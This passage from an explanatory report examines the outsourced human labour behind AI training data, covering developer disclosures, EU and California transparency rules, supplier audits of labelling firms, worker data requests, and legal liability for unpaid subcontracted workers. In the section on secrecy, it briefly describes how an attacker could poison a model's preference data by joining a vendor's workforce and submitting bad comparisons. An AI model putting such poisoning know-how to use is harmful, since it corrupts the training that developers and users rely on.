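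Silva reported that Google, Amazon and Meta refused to name their annotation services. The index confirms this only for Google, which declined to name its sources of human-made data for "safety and security reasons". Amazon and Meta scored poorly on data acquisition, which is consistent with Silva's report, but those scores also cover web crawling and licensing, so they can't confirm it on their own.

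System cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, add some detail. In its May 2025 card for Claude 4, Anthropic said that it used data work platforms for preference comparisons, safety evaluation and attempts to make the model misbehave. It said it would work only with platforms that shared its belief in fair pay, but did not name them. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 mentioned data from "human trainers" but did not say more about who they were. Google said that Gemini 2.5's later training data included written responses and human preferences. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and, according to Wan and colleagues, stopped disclosing its instructions for creating data.

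Of these descriptions, Anthropic's is the most informative about workers because it at least explains what they did. An outsider could not use any of them to match a guideline to a group of workers, or to match either one to a training run.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* sets out the format. The duty took effect in August 2025, and enforcement started a year later.

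The template has headings for public datasets, private datasets from third parties, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources. Hugging Face's earlier proposal, *EU Training Data Transparency*, listed data bought from data workers as a type that needed its own kind of documentation, but the final template has no heading for it. The omission is less surprising given the summary's purpose, which *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes as helping people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. A novelist can use the summary to look for pirated books, but it wasn't designed to show an auditor whose work shaped a chatbot's behavior.

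OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) covers data work in two sentences under "other sources". It states that "OpenAI and our vendors create data" for many tasks, and gives the example of experienced professionals producing realistic office work. The summary names no vendor, country or guideline.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro, mentions human preference data and, separately, datasets that come directly from Google's workforce. It doesn't specify whether that workforce includes people at outsourcing firms. The summary also covers a family of models, from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so readers can't tell which preference data was used to train which model.

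The enforcement date did at least prompt more providers to publish summaries. Only four had done so before then, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*. By 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries and thought about 20 were missing. In its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries and reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance.

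Regulators can see more than the public can. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that providers must also keep detailed technical documentation and share information with regulators. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed, that documentation should describe the methods and resources a company used to annotate data, so the AI Office could ask how OpenAI's vendors work. But a company could describe its annotation methods without listing every guideline version or subcontractor.

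California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites. The summary must give the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, when the developer first used it, and whether the developer cleaned or modified it. For labelled data, it must also describe the types of label. The law covers data work more directly than the EU template does, but a developer could probably comply by writing that people had ranked answers by quality. Developers don't have to disclose the labelling guidelines, the workers' locations or the subcontractors' names.

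### Are secrecy and privacy good reasons?

Companies have real secrets to protect. A competitor could have benefited from the Google manuals that Scale AI left exposed. Anthropic calls its information proprietary on 27 of the index's 100 indicators. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the EU summary as a balance between transparency and trade secrets.

Google's main argument is that detailed information about training data would help attackers reconstruct or manipulate it. This is plausible for data work. Someone who knew which vendor supplied a model's preference comparisons could join that vendor's workforce and submit bad comparisons, and the trade in worker accounts suggests that joining might not be hard.

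These are good reasons not to publish current guidelines in full. They are weaker reasons for withholding the number of tiers, the dates of guideline changes or the countries where people worked. The names of many vendors are already public, as Silva's map shows. IBM earned every point for data acquisition, which suggests that companies have some choice about what they disclose. But IBM sells mainly to businesses that want assurances about training data, so its incentives differ from those of a company with a popular chatbot.

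Workers' privacy gets too little attention. A full provenance record of the meat question would also log each worker's moral opinions. A contractor could use that record to identify employees it considers troublesome during a hunt for a journalist's sources, like the one Grace described at Sama.

Replacing workers' names with codes would solve much of the privacy problem. An auditor needs to know that one person made 300 of the choices under version 4 of the guidelines, but not who she is. Codes protect people less well in a small group. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, so country and qualifications might have been enough to identify a worker. Public reports should therefore describe groups, and auditors should see individual entries only under strict conditions.

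### Does it matter where a value came from?

An auditor with time for only one kind of audit should probably test the model's behaviour rather than trace its provenance records. A chatbot affects users through its answers, and a model can give dangerous advice even with complete records or behave well without any. Behavioural tests also pick up the effects of everything in training, including raw text that no data worker saw.

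If the test finds that the chatbot takes a side on meat 27% of the time, the right response depends on the cause. The developer may have chosen this, in which case the public can argue with its policy. Or a contractor may have caused it by accident, in which case the developer should correct the data and find out what else that contractor changed. No one can tell which happened from the chatbot's behaviour alone, so without records the developer can offer whichever explanation is more convenient.

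Records can also improve the tests. An auditor who learned that tier 2 had asked for "direct" answers would know to try questions about euthanasia and gun control as well, topics that a tester without that information might never think to connect.

Even with a full record, the cause of a model's behavior can remain uncertain. OpenAI's researchers, for example, only suspected that their own instruction had made InstructGPT hedge. A manager's signature on a rule also doesn't prove that the manager foresaw its effect.

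### What a confidential auditor could find out

Most of the objections are to publishing the records. An auditor who read them in confidence could compare each version of the guidelines with the company's published principles and check a sample of the discarded answers. The auditor could also have the lead firm retrain a reward model without one contractor's work. The public would learn the auditor's conclusion, for instance that a supplier's rewording caused the behaviour, without seeing the guidelines.

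This kind of access is rare. At most two of the 13 companies in the index, IBM and Writer, earned the point for naming a financially independent organisation with direct access to their training data.

Auditing training data would require access to more than the lead firm. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, reviewed research and laws on AI hiring tools, which often combine software from several vendors. New York City requires employers to obtain bias audits of these tools but doesn't require vendors to take part, and vendors can refuse by citing trade secrets. Research they cite found that only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. They argue that even if every company cooperated, none would have enough information to audit the whole system. An auditor of training data would be refused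 access in the same way at tier 2 unless each contract required the next company to grant it.

The auditor would also need to be free to report problems to a regulator or the public. Otherwise the company could keep the findings private and change nothing.

Labelling software could easily attach a guideline version and a contractor code to each answer, but this would help auditors only with future models. If a lead firm has already trained on tier 2's spreadsheet, and tier 2 has deleted its files, an auditor might still establish that the labelling choices came from an undisclosed subcontractor. The auditor could then retrain the reward model without those choices and measure the difference, but would have to rely on the workers' memories of the instructions.

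## Do supplier audits show what happens lower in the chain?

Clothing and electronics brands have long sent inspectors to check how their suppliers treat workers. In a supplier audit, the inspector checks a site against the buyer's code of conduct, which is usually part of the supplier's contract. An AI company could order an audit of an outsourcing firm in Nairobi or Manila, but it would learn much less about people working for the firm's subcontractors than about those working at the audited site.

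In a typical audit, the supplier gives the buyer a list of the sites that do the work, and the buyer decides which to inspect. Either company may choose and pay the auditing firm. The auditors walk round the building, read the payroll and time sheets, and interview some workers, usually on the premises. They write up any violations and agree a deadline for fixing them. The report goes to whoever paid for it and usually to the buyer, but workers rarely get a copy.

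Auditors don't visit undeclared subcontractors because they aren't on the list of sites to audit. Tuba Group's main factory in Bangladesh passed a Walmart audit, and Tuba then moved Walmart's order to the Tazreen factory. Walmart could have inspected the main factory more often and still not learned where its clothes were being made.

Auditors can also misjudge the sites they do visit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 under SA8000, a working-conditions standard created by a respected nonprofit. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

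### When auditors report fewer violations

Short and colleagues studied what influences auditors by analysing nearly 17,000 audits that one of the world's largest auditing firms had carried out at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. The firm's auditors reported fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the same supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, when all its members were men, and when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit.

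An auditor returning to a factory may concentrate on the problems they noticed last time, or may have become friendly with the managers. Experience could plausibly have led auditors to record more violations or fewer. Managers of auditors told the researchers that experience teaches auditors tricks, such as how to tell that a factory uses child labour when no children are there that day. But research on government inspectors suggests that new ones tend to go by the book and cite everything. All-male teams may have recorded fewer violations because some women are more willing to tell another woman about harassment, though whether this was the reason can't be determined from the number of violations.

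Who pays for an audit affects its results, because a supplier that pays for its own can hire a more forgiving firm the next year.

These findings make a short list of violations hard to interpret:

reported violations = actual violations × share that auditors notice × share of those that they write down

Suppose one labelling centre has 20 violations, and its auditors notice ten and report six. Another centre has ten violations, but a better team notices eight and reports them all. A client comparing the two reports would prefer the first centre, even though it has twice as many violations.

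The researchers used records of past audits and did not assign the teams at random. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from other suppliers in ways that also affect the number of violations.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used random assignment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an Indian state where heavily polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). This was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had probably not taken them all.

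The experiment lasted two years and included all 473 plants that were subject to the audit rules for private firms in two industrial regions. Half the plants in each region, chosen at random, moved to a new system in which they no longer chose their auditors, auditors were paid from a central pool, and a second team repeated some of the measurements without warning. The other half kept the old system.

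Under the old system, auditors falsely reported in 29% of audits that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably attracted less attention than a spotless result would have. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

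The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They did find some separate, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Each part has a possible equivalent in data work:

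| The new system in Gujarat | A version for data work |
|---|---|
| Each plant had to use an auditor assigned at random | An independent body assigns auditors to outsourcing firms |
| A central pool paid a flat fee that covered the cost of proper measurements | Lead firms pay into a shared fund, which covers the cost of a proper visit |
| A second team repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced | A second team interviews some workers away from the office and checks what reached their bank accounts |
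| From the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy | The fund pays more to auditors whose findings the second team confirms |

This system would work for pay, working hours and contract length, because a second team can check them against records. Fear of a manager is harder to recheck, since a worker may trust one interviewer and not another. Enforcement would also differ from Gujarat, where the regulator could fine or close a plant. An AI company that received a bad report on a supplier might ignore it, or drop the supplier and put the workers out of a job.

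The regulator also knew where its plants were. Assigning auditors at random makes their reports more honest, but it doesn't help anyone find sites they don't already know about.

### When more auditing leads to more hiding

Frequent audits could make conditions worse. In 2016 the operations researchers Erica Plambeck and Terry Taylor published a mathematical model of a supplier that can respond to audits by taking more care to prevent harm or by putting more effort into deceiving the auditor, for example by coaching workers or falsifying records. More auditing gives the supplier more reason to do both. But a supplier that is good at hiding problems gains less from fixing them, so it may hide more and take less care.

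Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a supplier makes its staff work unpaid overtime and will lose $100,000 if auditors discover it. If the supplier does nothing, discovery is certain. Reducing the overtime costs $10,000 and lowers the chance of discovery to 50%. Coaching the workers and keeping false time sheets costs $20,000 and lowers the chance to 20%.

| Supplier's choice | Expected cost with a 30% chance of an audit | Expected cost with a 60% chance of an audit |
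|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Reduce the overtime | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| Hide the overtime | $26,000 | $32,000 |
| Reduce it and hide the rest | $33,000 | $36,000 |

With a 30% chance of an audit, the supplier does best by reducing unpaid overtime. If the buyer doubles the number of audits, hiding the overtime becomes cheaper than reducing it, and staff go back to working the full unpaid hours.

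Plambeck and Taylor found that publishing bad audit reports or lending suppliers money for improvements could backfire in the same way, especially when a supplier is likely to avoid detection. Their argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But it seems likely in data work, because a subcontractor with no building or machinery is much easier to hide than a second factory.

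### Tracing tasks instead of visiting offices

An AI company could make it harder for suppliers to hide who does the work by auditing batches of tasks. It would pick a finished batch at random, ask its tier 1 supplier who did the work, and follow the payments to those people. The middleman in the study by Caro and colleagues learned about unauthorised clothing factories in much the same way.

This wouldn't require tracing every batch. Suppose tier 1 secretly passes on 5% of its batches and the lead firm traces 60. The chance that all 60 stayed at tier 1 is:

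0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046

The lead firm therefore has about a 95% chance of picking at least one batch that went elsewhere. Sixty visits to tier 1's office might not reveal that any work went elsewhere. Tier 1 could still lie about who did the work, so the auditor would need to see payments and speak to the workers. The lead firm would also need the right to make these checks in its contract with tier 1, and tier 1 would need the same right in its contract with tier 2.

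No AI company has published the results of such an audit. The most detailed outside inspections of data work suppliers come from Fairwork, the academic project whose scores Silva used.

### How Fairwork scores a company

Fairwork (2025) judges companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each of these five principles carries two points, and a company can earn the second only if it has the first. On pay, for example, the first point requires the legal minimum wage for all hours worked, and the second requires a living wage. To earn the second point on contracts, a company must, among other things, have a reliable way to check that its subcontractors meet its own standards.

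The researchers use public documents, evidence from managers, and interviews or surveys with workers. They give a point only when they have enough proof, so a missing point doesn't necessarily mean the company broke the rule. The company then sees a provisional score and can raise it by supplying more evidence or changing its practices.

The German development ministry funded the Sama assessment through GIZ, and the researchers declare they took no money from Sama or any other company. This arrangement avoids the conflict of interest in Gujarat's old system, where plants paid their own auditors. But a company can still decide how much to show the researchers, and the three with published scores made different choices.

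| | Sama | Appen | Humans in the Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 out of 10 | 4 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |
| Operations covered | Kenya and Uganda | One office in the Philippines | Bulgaria and some subcontractors |
| Evidence from workers | 32 people | 129 survey responses and 14 interviews | 19 survey responses and 6 interviews |
| Changes made or promised | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Subcontractors examined? | No | No | Partly |

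The scores are not a reliable ranking. Humans in the Loop averaged about 125 active workers per quarter, while Sama had more than 3,000 in Kenya alone, and the researchers had different access at each company.

### Humans in the Loop and the missing 40%

Humans in the Loop is a Bulgarian company that gives data work to refugees and other people affected by conflict. It hires some workers directly and reaches others through charities and small businesses, mostly in western Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. *Who Powers AI?* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of the three assessments that examined work at a lower tier, in these partner organisations.

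Humans in the Loop had a minimum rate of 4 euros an hour, but some subcontracted workers received much less. One said that about 25% was lost to transaction fees and similar costs. The company then began contacting at least 10% of its workers each quarter to ask how much they had received. Its first check, in late 2024, found that workers in some places could be losing up to 40% to bank charges, currency conversion and tax, which would reduce 4 euros to 2.40.

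An auditor looking only at the company's pay policy would have missed that these workers earned less than it promised. Fraud wasn't necessarily the cause, since some of them lived in war zones under international sanctions, where moving money is expensive.

Humans in the Loop raised its minimum to 5 euros and limited partners' deductions for bank, currency and related charges to 10%, so a worker would receive at least 4.50 euros. It also agreed to pay partners a separate fee equal to 20% of the project's cost. The quarterly check resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but the company runs it itself.

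Even in this assessment, the researchers could not recruit workers from every partner. Talks with the partner in Lebanon stalled, probably because of the violence there. Workers replied to the researchers through a secure page, but Humans in the Loop and its partners sent out the invitations, so a partner that wanted to keep its workers quiet could have withheld them.

### Do ethical suppliers treat workers better?

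Sama and Humans in the Loop both practise impact sourcing, which means giving outsourced work to disadvantaged people and presenting this to clients as a social benefit. The randomised trial in Nairobi provides serious support for the idea, because training and a referral to a job at Sama raised young people's earnings. Alyanak and colleagues identified 116 outsourcing firms in data work and content moderation and found that 19 of them (16%) described themselves in similar terms.

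Critics argue that this language can hide insecure jobs, intrusive surveillance and unpaid wages. A company can hire the people it promised to hire and still treat them badly. The trial measured whether a job at Sama was better than the alternatives, whereas Fairwork assesses whether the job meets a minimum standard, so their findings can both be correct.

Sama's record shows how much an assessment depends on access. Fairwork first assessed the company in 2023 and gave it no points, then raised the score to 5 out of 10 after Sama provided more evidence and introduced or promised 24 changes. The initial score fits what Muldoon and colleagues found at Sama's centres that year, but the two investigations weren't independent, because Fairwork's director, Mark Graham, was one of Muldoon's co-authors.

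Sama agreed to take part in the follow-up but did not let the researchers visit its offices or survey the whole workforce. Fairwork recruited workers through unions, other organisations and social media. This may have attracted people with complaints, but the workers did not have to speak to researchers in front of their managers.

The fall from 5 points to 3 doesn't prove that conditions got worse, because Fairwork gave points for some promises in 2023 but counted only policies and practices already in place in 2025. For seven of the 24 commitments, Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had done what it promised. One of the seven was to make one-year contracts the default, which Sama had not done.

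Sama made some small changes in Kenya. It raised its lowest monthly salary by 2.3%, from 30,120 shillings to 30,805 (about $238). Sama said it based its wages on the Anker method, a widely used way of calculating a living wage, but Fairwork found that its calculation left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants. After workers reported unpaid meetings and corrections, Sama changed its overtime policy to count this time as paid work.

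Sama also adopted a policy protecting the right to join a union. One worker told the researchers that freedom of speech existed "on paper but not in practice", and others feared losing their jobs if they complained. An auditor who read only the policy would have marked it as an improvement.

Fairwork finished scoring Sama in October 2025, six months before the company announced more than 1,100 redundancies in Nairobi. Sama had earned a contracts point partly by making workers' contracts last as long as client projects. This is better than a series of very short contracts, but it offers little protection when the client ends the project. The assessment also left out the only known lower tier, the 1% of Sama's workforce that it hired through another company in India.

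### One Appen office among a million freelancers

Appen gave researchers more access. They visited its office in Imus, near Manila, and Appen advertised their survey by email and on noticeboards. The survey received 129 responses, from about 9% of the roughly 1,400 data workers there (Fairwork, 2025).

But this assessment did not cover Appen's crowd of freelancers, which the company claims numbers more than a million worldwide. Little more than one in a thousand people in Appen's network work at the Imus office, and they are formally employed, unlike the freelancers. A client buying work from the crowd would learn very little from the score of 4 out of 10.

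The site visit did reveal a lot about the office. On some projects, software counted workers as idle after two minutes without activity. One woman said that annotators asked each other to click their mouse so that they could go to the toilet. These workers responded to close monitoring by hiding something, as the supplier does in Plambeck and Taylor's model, though they hid only toilet breaks.

Appen disputed part of the assessment. Its office staff earned about 16,223 pesos a month, or $278, which was above the legal minimum but below the living wage Fairwork used. Appen argued that the living wage figure should apply to a family, which may have several earners. The IBON Foundation, which calculates the figure, told Fairwork to apply it to each worker because nobody could know how many earners each family had. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them can decide whether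 a company scores the point.

Managers and workers also disagreed about how long unpaid leave lasted when a client had no tasks. Appen said it was usually no more than a week, but the same woman said she had sometimes waited months. Payroll records could probably settle this.

During the assessment, Appen added mental health support for content moderators, stopped using screen-monitoring software, and set up a monthly forum where workers could raise concerns. It also removed a privacy notice clause that allowed it to collect data on union membership. Appen called permanent contracts and paid leave for newer staff near-term goals but had introduced neither.

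These assessments are voluntary, so a supplier with something to hide can refuse. To address this, Fairwork launched a certification scheme for the lead firms at the top of the chain. A firm that joins has its suppliers mapped and reviewed, and researchers return one or two years later to check for changes. A lead firm can pressure a supplier that would refuse Fairwork, but the mapping will still miss subcontractors that the supplier conceals.

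### Inspection by the workers themselves

Workers can also do some of the inspecting. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The company normally has a month to reply and must also explain why it uses the data and who has received it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can usually demand the recipients' names, rather than a general description such as "business partners".

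A data worker could use such a request to obtain a contract, a record of hours, performance scores, and perhaps the name of the next company up the chain. Unlike in a typical audit, the supplier doesn't choose who asks, and the worker gets the answer directly.

This right can also help people outside Europe, because the GDPR covers data that a company handles through its European operations, wherever the person lives. Research published in 2026 describes content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria who used European data law to obtain their contracts.

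A worker who makes an access request must know which company to ask, and the answer covers only that worker's data. If a subcontractor passed on finished labels without names, the company above it may have no data on the person who made them. Companies can also withhold some information to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy.

Some companies may not answer at all. On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb accused Scale AI of this in five complaints over its Outlier platform. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) announces filings in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, each on behalf of an individual worker. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that Scale has no main office in the EU, so the cases did not go to a single lead regulator.

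The complaints also allege that Outlier tracked people while they worked and required repeated biometric identity checks. The French complaint says that one tool recorded cursor movements and typing, and the Dutch one includes a worker's network recording that allegedly shows connections to LinkedIn, Google and other companies. "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" asked Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb. If they did know, advertising companies may have received information that a confidentiality agreement would stop a worker from sharing with a union.

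Scale called the allegations unfounded and inaccurate. It said it disclosed its practices and required consent, and that its tools verified identities, prevented fraud, protected confidential projects and ensured correct payment, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). A spokesperson added that workers on some projects could choose to turn on a separate tool that recorded their time and screen activity.

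The trade in Outlier accounts gives Scale a good reason to check who is working. The trade is a weaker reason for connecting workers' browsers to advertising companies, if that is what happened, and it wouldn't explain unanswered access requests. noyb has asked the regulators to investigate and consider fines, but its announcement gave no date for a decision.

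## What could make the AI company legally answerable?

A GDPR complaint can force a company to hand over a worker's data, but it can't make an AI company pay wages that a subcontractor owes. That requires a law or contract that makes the AI company answerable to workers it never hired.

An invented case helps to compare the ways an AI company could be made legally answerable. An American AI company sells €2 billion of services a year in the European Union but employs only a few hundred people there. It buys preference comparisons from a crowdwork platform (tier 1), which passes some of the work to an outsourcing firm in Nairobi (tier 2). The firm hires Amina to do the comparisons on her laptop at home, then closes owing her three months' pay, 90,000 shillings (about $700). The AI company has paid the platform in full, and the platform has paid the firm.

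| Route | Who answers | How far down it reaches | What someone must show | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint employment | Any company that shares an employer's control | Any tier where that control exists | Control over matters such as pay, hours or discipline | Wages, notice, union bargaining |
| Chain liability | A contractor higher in the chain | One tier or all of them, depending on the law | The debt, and how the companies are connected | Payment of the debt |
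| Due diligence law | Large companies | Direct suppliers or the whole chain | That the company neglected a serious risk | Orders, fines and sometimes damages |
| Platform-work law | The platform, and sometimes its intermediaries | From the platform down to the worker | How the platform organises the work | Employee status, reasons for automated decisions |
| Agreement between buyers and unions | The companies that sign | The suppliers that the agreement covers | A breach of the agreement | An arbitration award |

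### Joint employment depends on control

In joint employment, two companies share an employer's duties because both control the work. A Kenyan judge used similar reasoning in the provisional 2023 ruling that called Meta the moderators' true employer.

Countries differ on how much control is enough. In the United States, the NLRB's 2020 rule requires substantial, direct and immediate control over matters such as pay, hours, hiring or discipline. The board later adopted a broader test that also counted control a company had reserved in a contract but never used. A federal court in Texas struck that test down in March 2024.

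Workers can win a claim against the client and still gain nothing if the client ends the contract. Cognizant employed a team in Austin, Texas, that worked on YouTube Music. The NLRB decided that Google was also the team's employer, and in January 2024 it found that both companies had unlawfully refused to bargain with the team's union. The contract ended within weeks and the workers lost their jobs. A federal appeals court set the decision aside in 2025 because the contract had ended and there was nothing left to bargain about.

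Amina would probably lose a joint employment claim. The AI company wrote the labelling guidelines, but the platform set the price of each task, and the outsourcing firm chose her and was supposed to pay her. She would have a better case if the AI company's own software had timed her work, as Meta's reportedly did at Sama. Lead firms therefore have an incentive to supervise their suppliers' workers less closely, because doing so makes them less likely to count as the workers' employer.

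### Did Kenya pass a liability shield?

GIZ reports that a 2024 Kenyan law already shields companies like Meta from liability for their subcontractors' working conditions, but it seems to have confused two bills with the same name. President William Ruto signed a Business Laws (Amendment) Bill on 11 December 2024, but EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025) describes changes to laws on banking, product standards and special economic zones.

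The outsourcing bill began in the Senate, which passed it on 7 August 2025, according to the Senate of Kenya's *Bills Tracker* (2026). Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* (2025) reported that this vote made the bill law, but the National Assembly had not yet considered it. The Assembly passed it on 19 August 2026 and was due to return it to the Senate for reconsideration. Two days later, the president had still not assented to it, according to the National Assembly of Kenya (2026).

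Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* reproduces the Kenyan bill as introduced in the Senate. The bill would make an outsourcing firm responsible for any claim that an employee brings under the employment contract, and would stop the firm from arguing that another company benefited from the work. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents this as a way of holding those firms to account. The Senate version doesn't mention immunity for clients, but Nation reported that Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, told The EastAfrican that the bill grants technology companies immunity.

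Mutemi's reading is plausible. If the law makes the outsourcing firm responsible for "any claim", a client can argue that parliament has already chosen who must answer. But a court could reply that the clause doesn't make the firm the *only* company responsible.

The politicians behind the bill have explained it in different ways. Ruto told a Nairobi audience in December 2024 that Sama had planned to move to Uganda because of its legal trouble, and promised outsourcing companies that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". The bill's sponsor, Aaron Cheruiyot, said industry had asked for the changes to make Kenya more attractive to investors, Kenyans.co.ke reported. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, emphasised that the bill would recognise remote workers as employees, according to allAfrica.

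That recognition would help Amina prove that the outsourcing firm was her employer, but the firm has closed and has no money. The bill would also give the two companies that do have money a new argument for not paying her.

### Chain liability and German parcel drivers

Under chain liability, Amina would only have to prove what the firm owed her and that it was working for the platform or the AI company. She wouldn't have to show that either of them controlled her work or did anything wrong.

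Germany extended a rule of this kind to parcel delivery in November 2019. If a subcontractor fails to pay its drivers' social insurance contributions, the parcel company that hired it must pay them. The parcel company can protect itself by obtaining certificates that the subcontractor's contributions are up to date. It is normally liable only for the subcontractor it hired directly, but its liability can extend further down the chain if it used that subcontractor mainly to avoid liability. A separate German rule makes contractors guarantee the minimum wage throughout the chain below them.

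These rules can also change which supplier a company chooses. Suppose one supplier quotes $100,000 for a job that includes $60,000 in wages, but there is a 25% chance that it won't pay them. Another quotes $110,000 for the same job, with a 2% chance of not paying. Without chain liability, the first is $10,000 cheaper. With it, the client must add the wages that it can expect to cover:

first supplier: $100,000 + 0.25 × $60,000 = $115,000

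second supplier: $110,000 + 0.02 × $60,000 = $111,200

The reliable supplier is now cheaper, at least for a client that can estimate the risk.

The evidence of how well this worked in Germany is only indirect. In May 2023 the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, called for a ban on subcontracting in parcel delivery, so it evidently didn't think liability had solved the problem. Similarly, Germany introduced chain liability in the meat industry in 2017, then banned subcontracting in slaughterhouses from 2021 after Covid outbreaks among their workers. Conditions in both industries might still have been worse without the liability rules.

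An AI company might escape a rule copied from Germany, where contractors that pass on work they have promised to someone else must guarantee the minimum pay of the workers who do it. In 2019 the Federal Labour Court decided that a builder whose employer had not paid him could not claim his minimum pay from the developer of a Berlin shopping centre, because the developer had ordered the building for itself. An AI company could argue that it orders training data for itself too. Amina could then recover her wages from the platform, but the AI company would owe her nothing unless the law expressly covered clients.

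### Due diligence laws

A due diligence law requires a company to look for serious harm in its supply chain, try to prevent it, and deal with any it finds. It doesn't make the company guarantee a subcontractor's debts, so the AI company could comply and Amina could still go unpaid.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive could eventually cover the largest AI companies, but as of December 2026 no company has to follow it. An amendment that took effect on 18 March 2026 raised the thresholds for EU companies from 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide revenue to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026). Companies from outside the EU are covered if they have more than €1.5 billion in revenue within it. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies' duties start a year later, with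 reporting from January 2030, according to HSF Kramer's *Omnibus I update*.

The amendment also removed an EU-wide right to damages. Arthur Cox's *Omnibus I Directive Published* explains that each country's law will decide whether victims can sue. The maximum fine is now 3% of worldwide revenue, according to Particle News' *EU Omnibus Directive Takes Effect March 18, Scaling Back CSRD and CSDDD*. GIZ gives the earlier maximum as 5%.

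The invented AI company has €2 billion of EU sales, so it would have to comply with the directive from 2029. The directive covers a company's global "chain of activities", so the company should consider the risk of unpaid wages below the platform. A regulator could fine it for ignoring that risk, but Amina wouldn't receive the money. If she sued for damages in Europe, the court would usually apply Kenyan law, because she suffered the loss in Kenya.

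Three European countries already have laws of their own:

| Law | Companies covered | Suppliers covered | What it offers Amina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2023 | Those with at least 1,000 employees in Germany | Direct suppliers, and others once there are solid signs of abuse | Nothing, because the AI company has too few German employees |
| France, 2017 | French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide | Subsidiaries' and the company's own established suppliers | Nothing, because the AI company is American |
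| Norway, 2022 | Larger companies, including foreign ones that sell and pay tax in Norway | The whole chain | Possibly a right to ask questions |

The German law allows fines of up to €8 million or 2% of worldwide revenue, according to GIZ, but creates no new right to damages. In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to drop the law's annual reporting requirement and limit fines to serious breaches.

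French courts can order a company to improve its plan for preventing abuses, and victims can seek damages if a bad plan caused them harm. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered La Poste, the French postal company, to assess the risks among its subcontractors more carefully, after a union sued over undocumented workers in parcel delivery. The court declined to order the specific protective measures the union wanted, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 2025. If Amina's AI company had been French, she would have had to prove that a better plan would have got her paid in order to win damages.

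In Norway, anyone can ask a company how it deals with harm in its supply chain, and the company normally has three weeks to answer. It can refuse to reveal trade secrets, but it must disclose any actual human rights violations it knows about. If the invented company pays tax in Norway, Amina or a journalist could ask whether it knew that the outsourcing firm wasn't paying people, though the company could truthfully answer that it didn't.

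GIZ also points out that regulators designed these laws for visible workplaces. The laws don't require companies to keep or disclose task logs or records of rejected work and pay per task, the records that would show whether someone working from home was paid the right amount.

### Platform-work rules stop below the client

The EU's Platform Work Directive deals more directly with people like Amina, but only if they work in the EU. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. If facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. People hired through an intermediary must get the same protection as those hired directly. Countries can do this by making the platform and the intermediary jointly liable, though the directive requires joint liability only "where appropriate".

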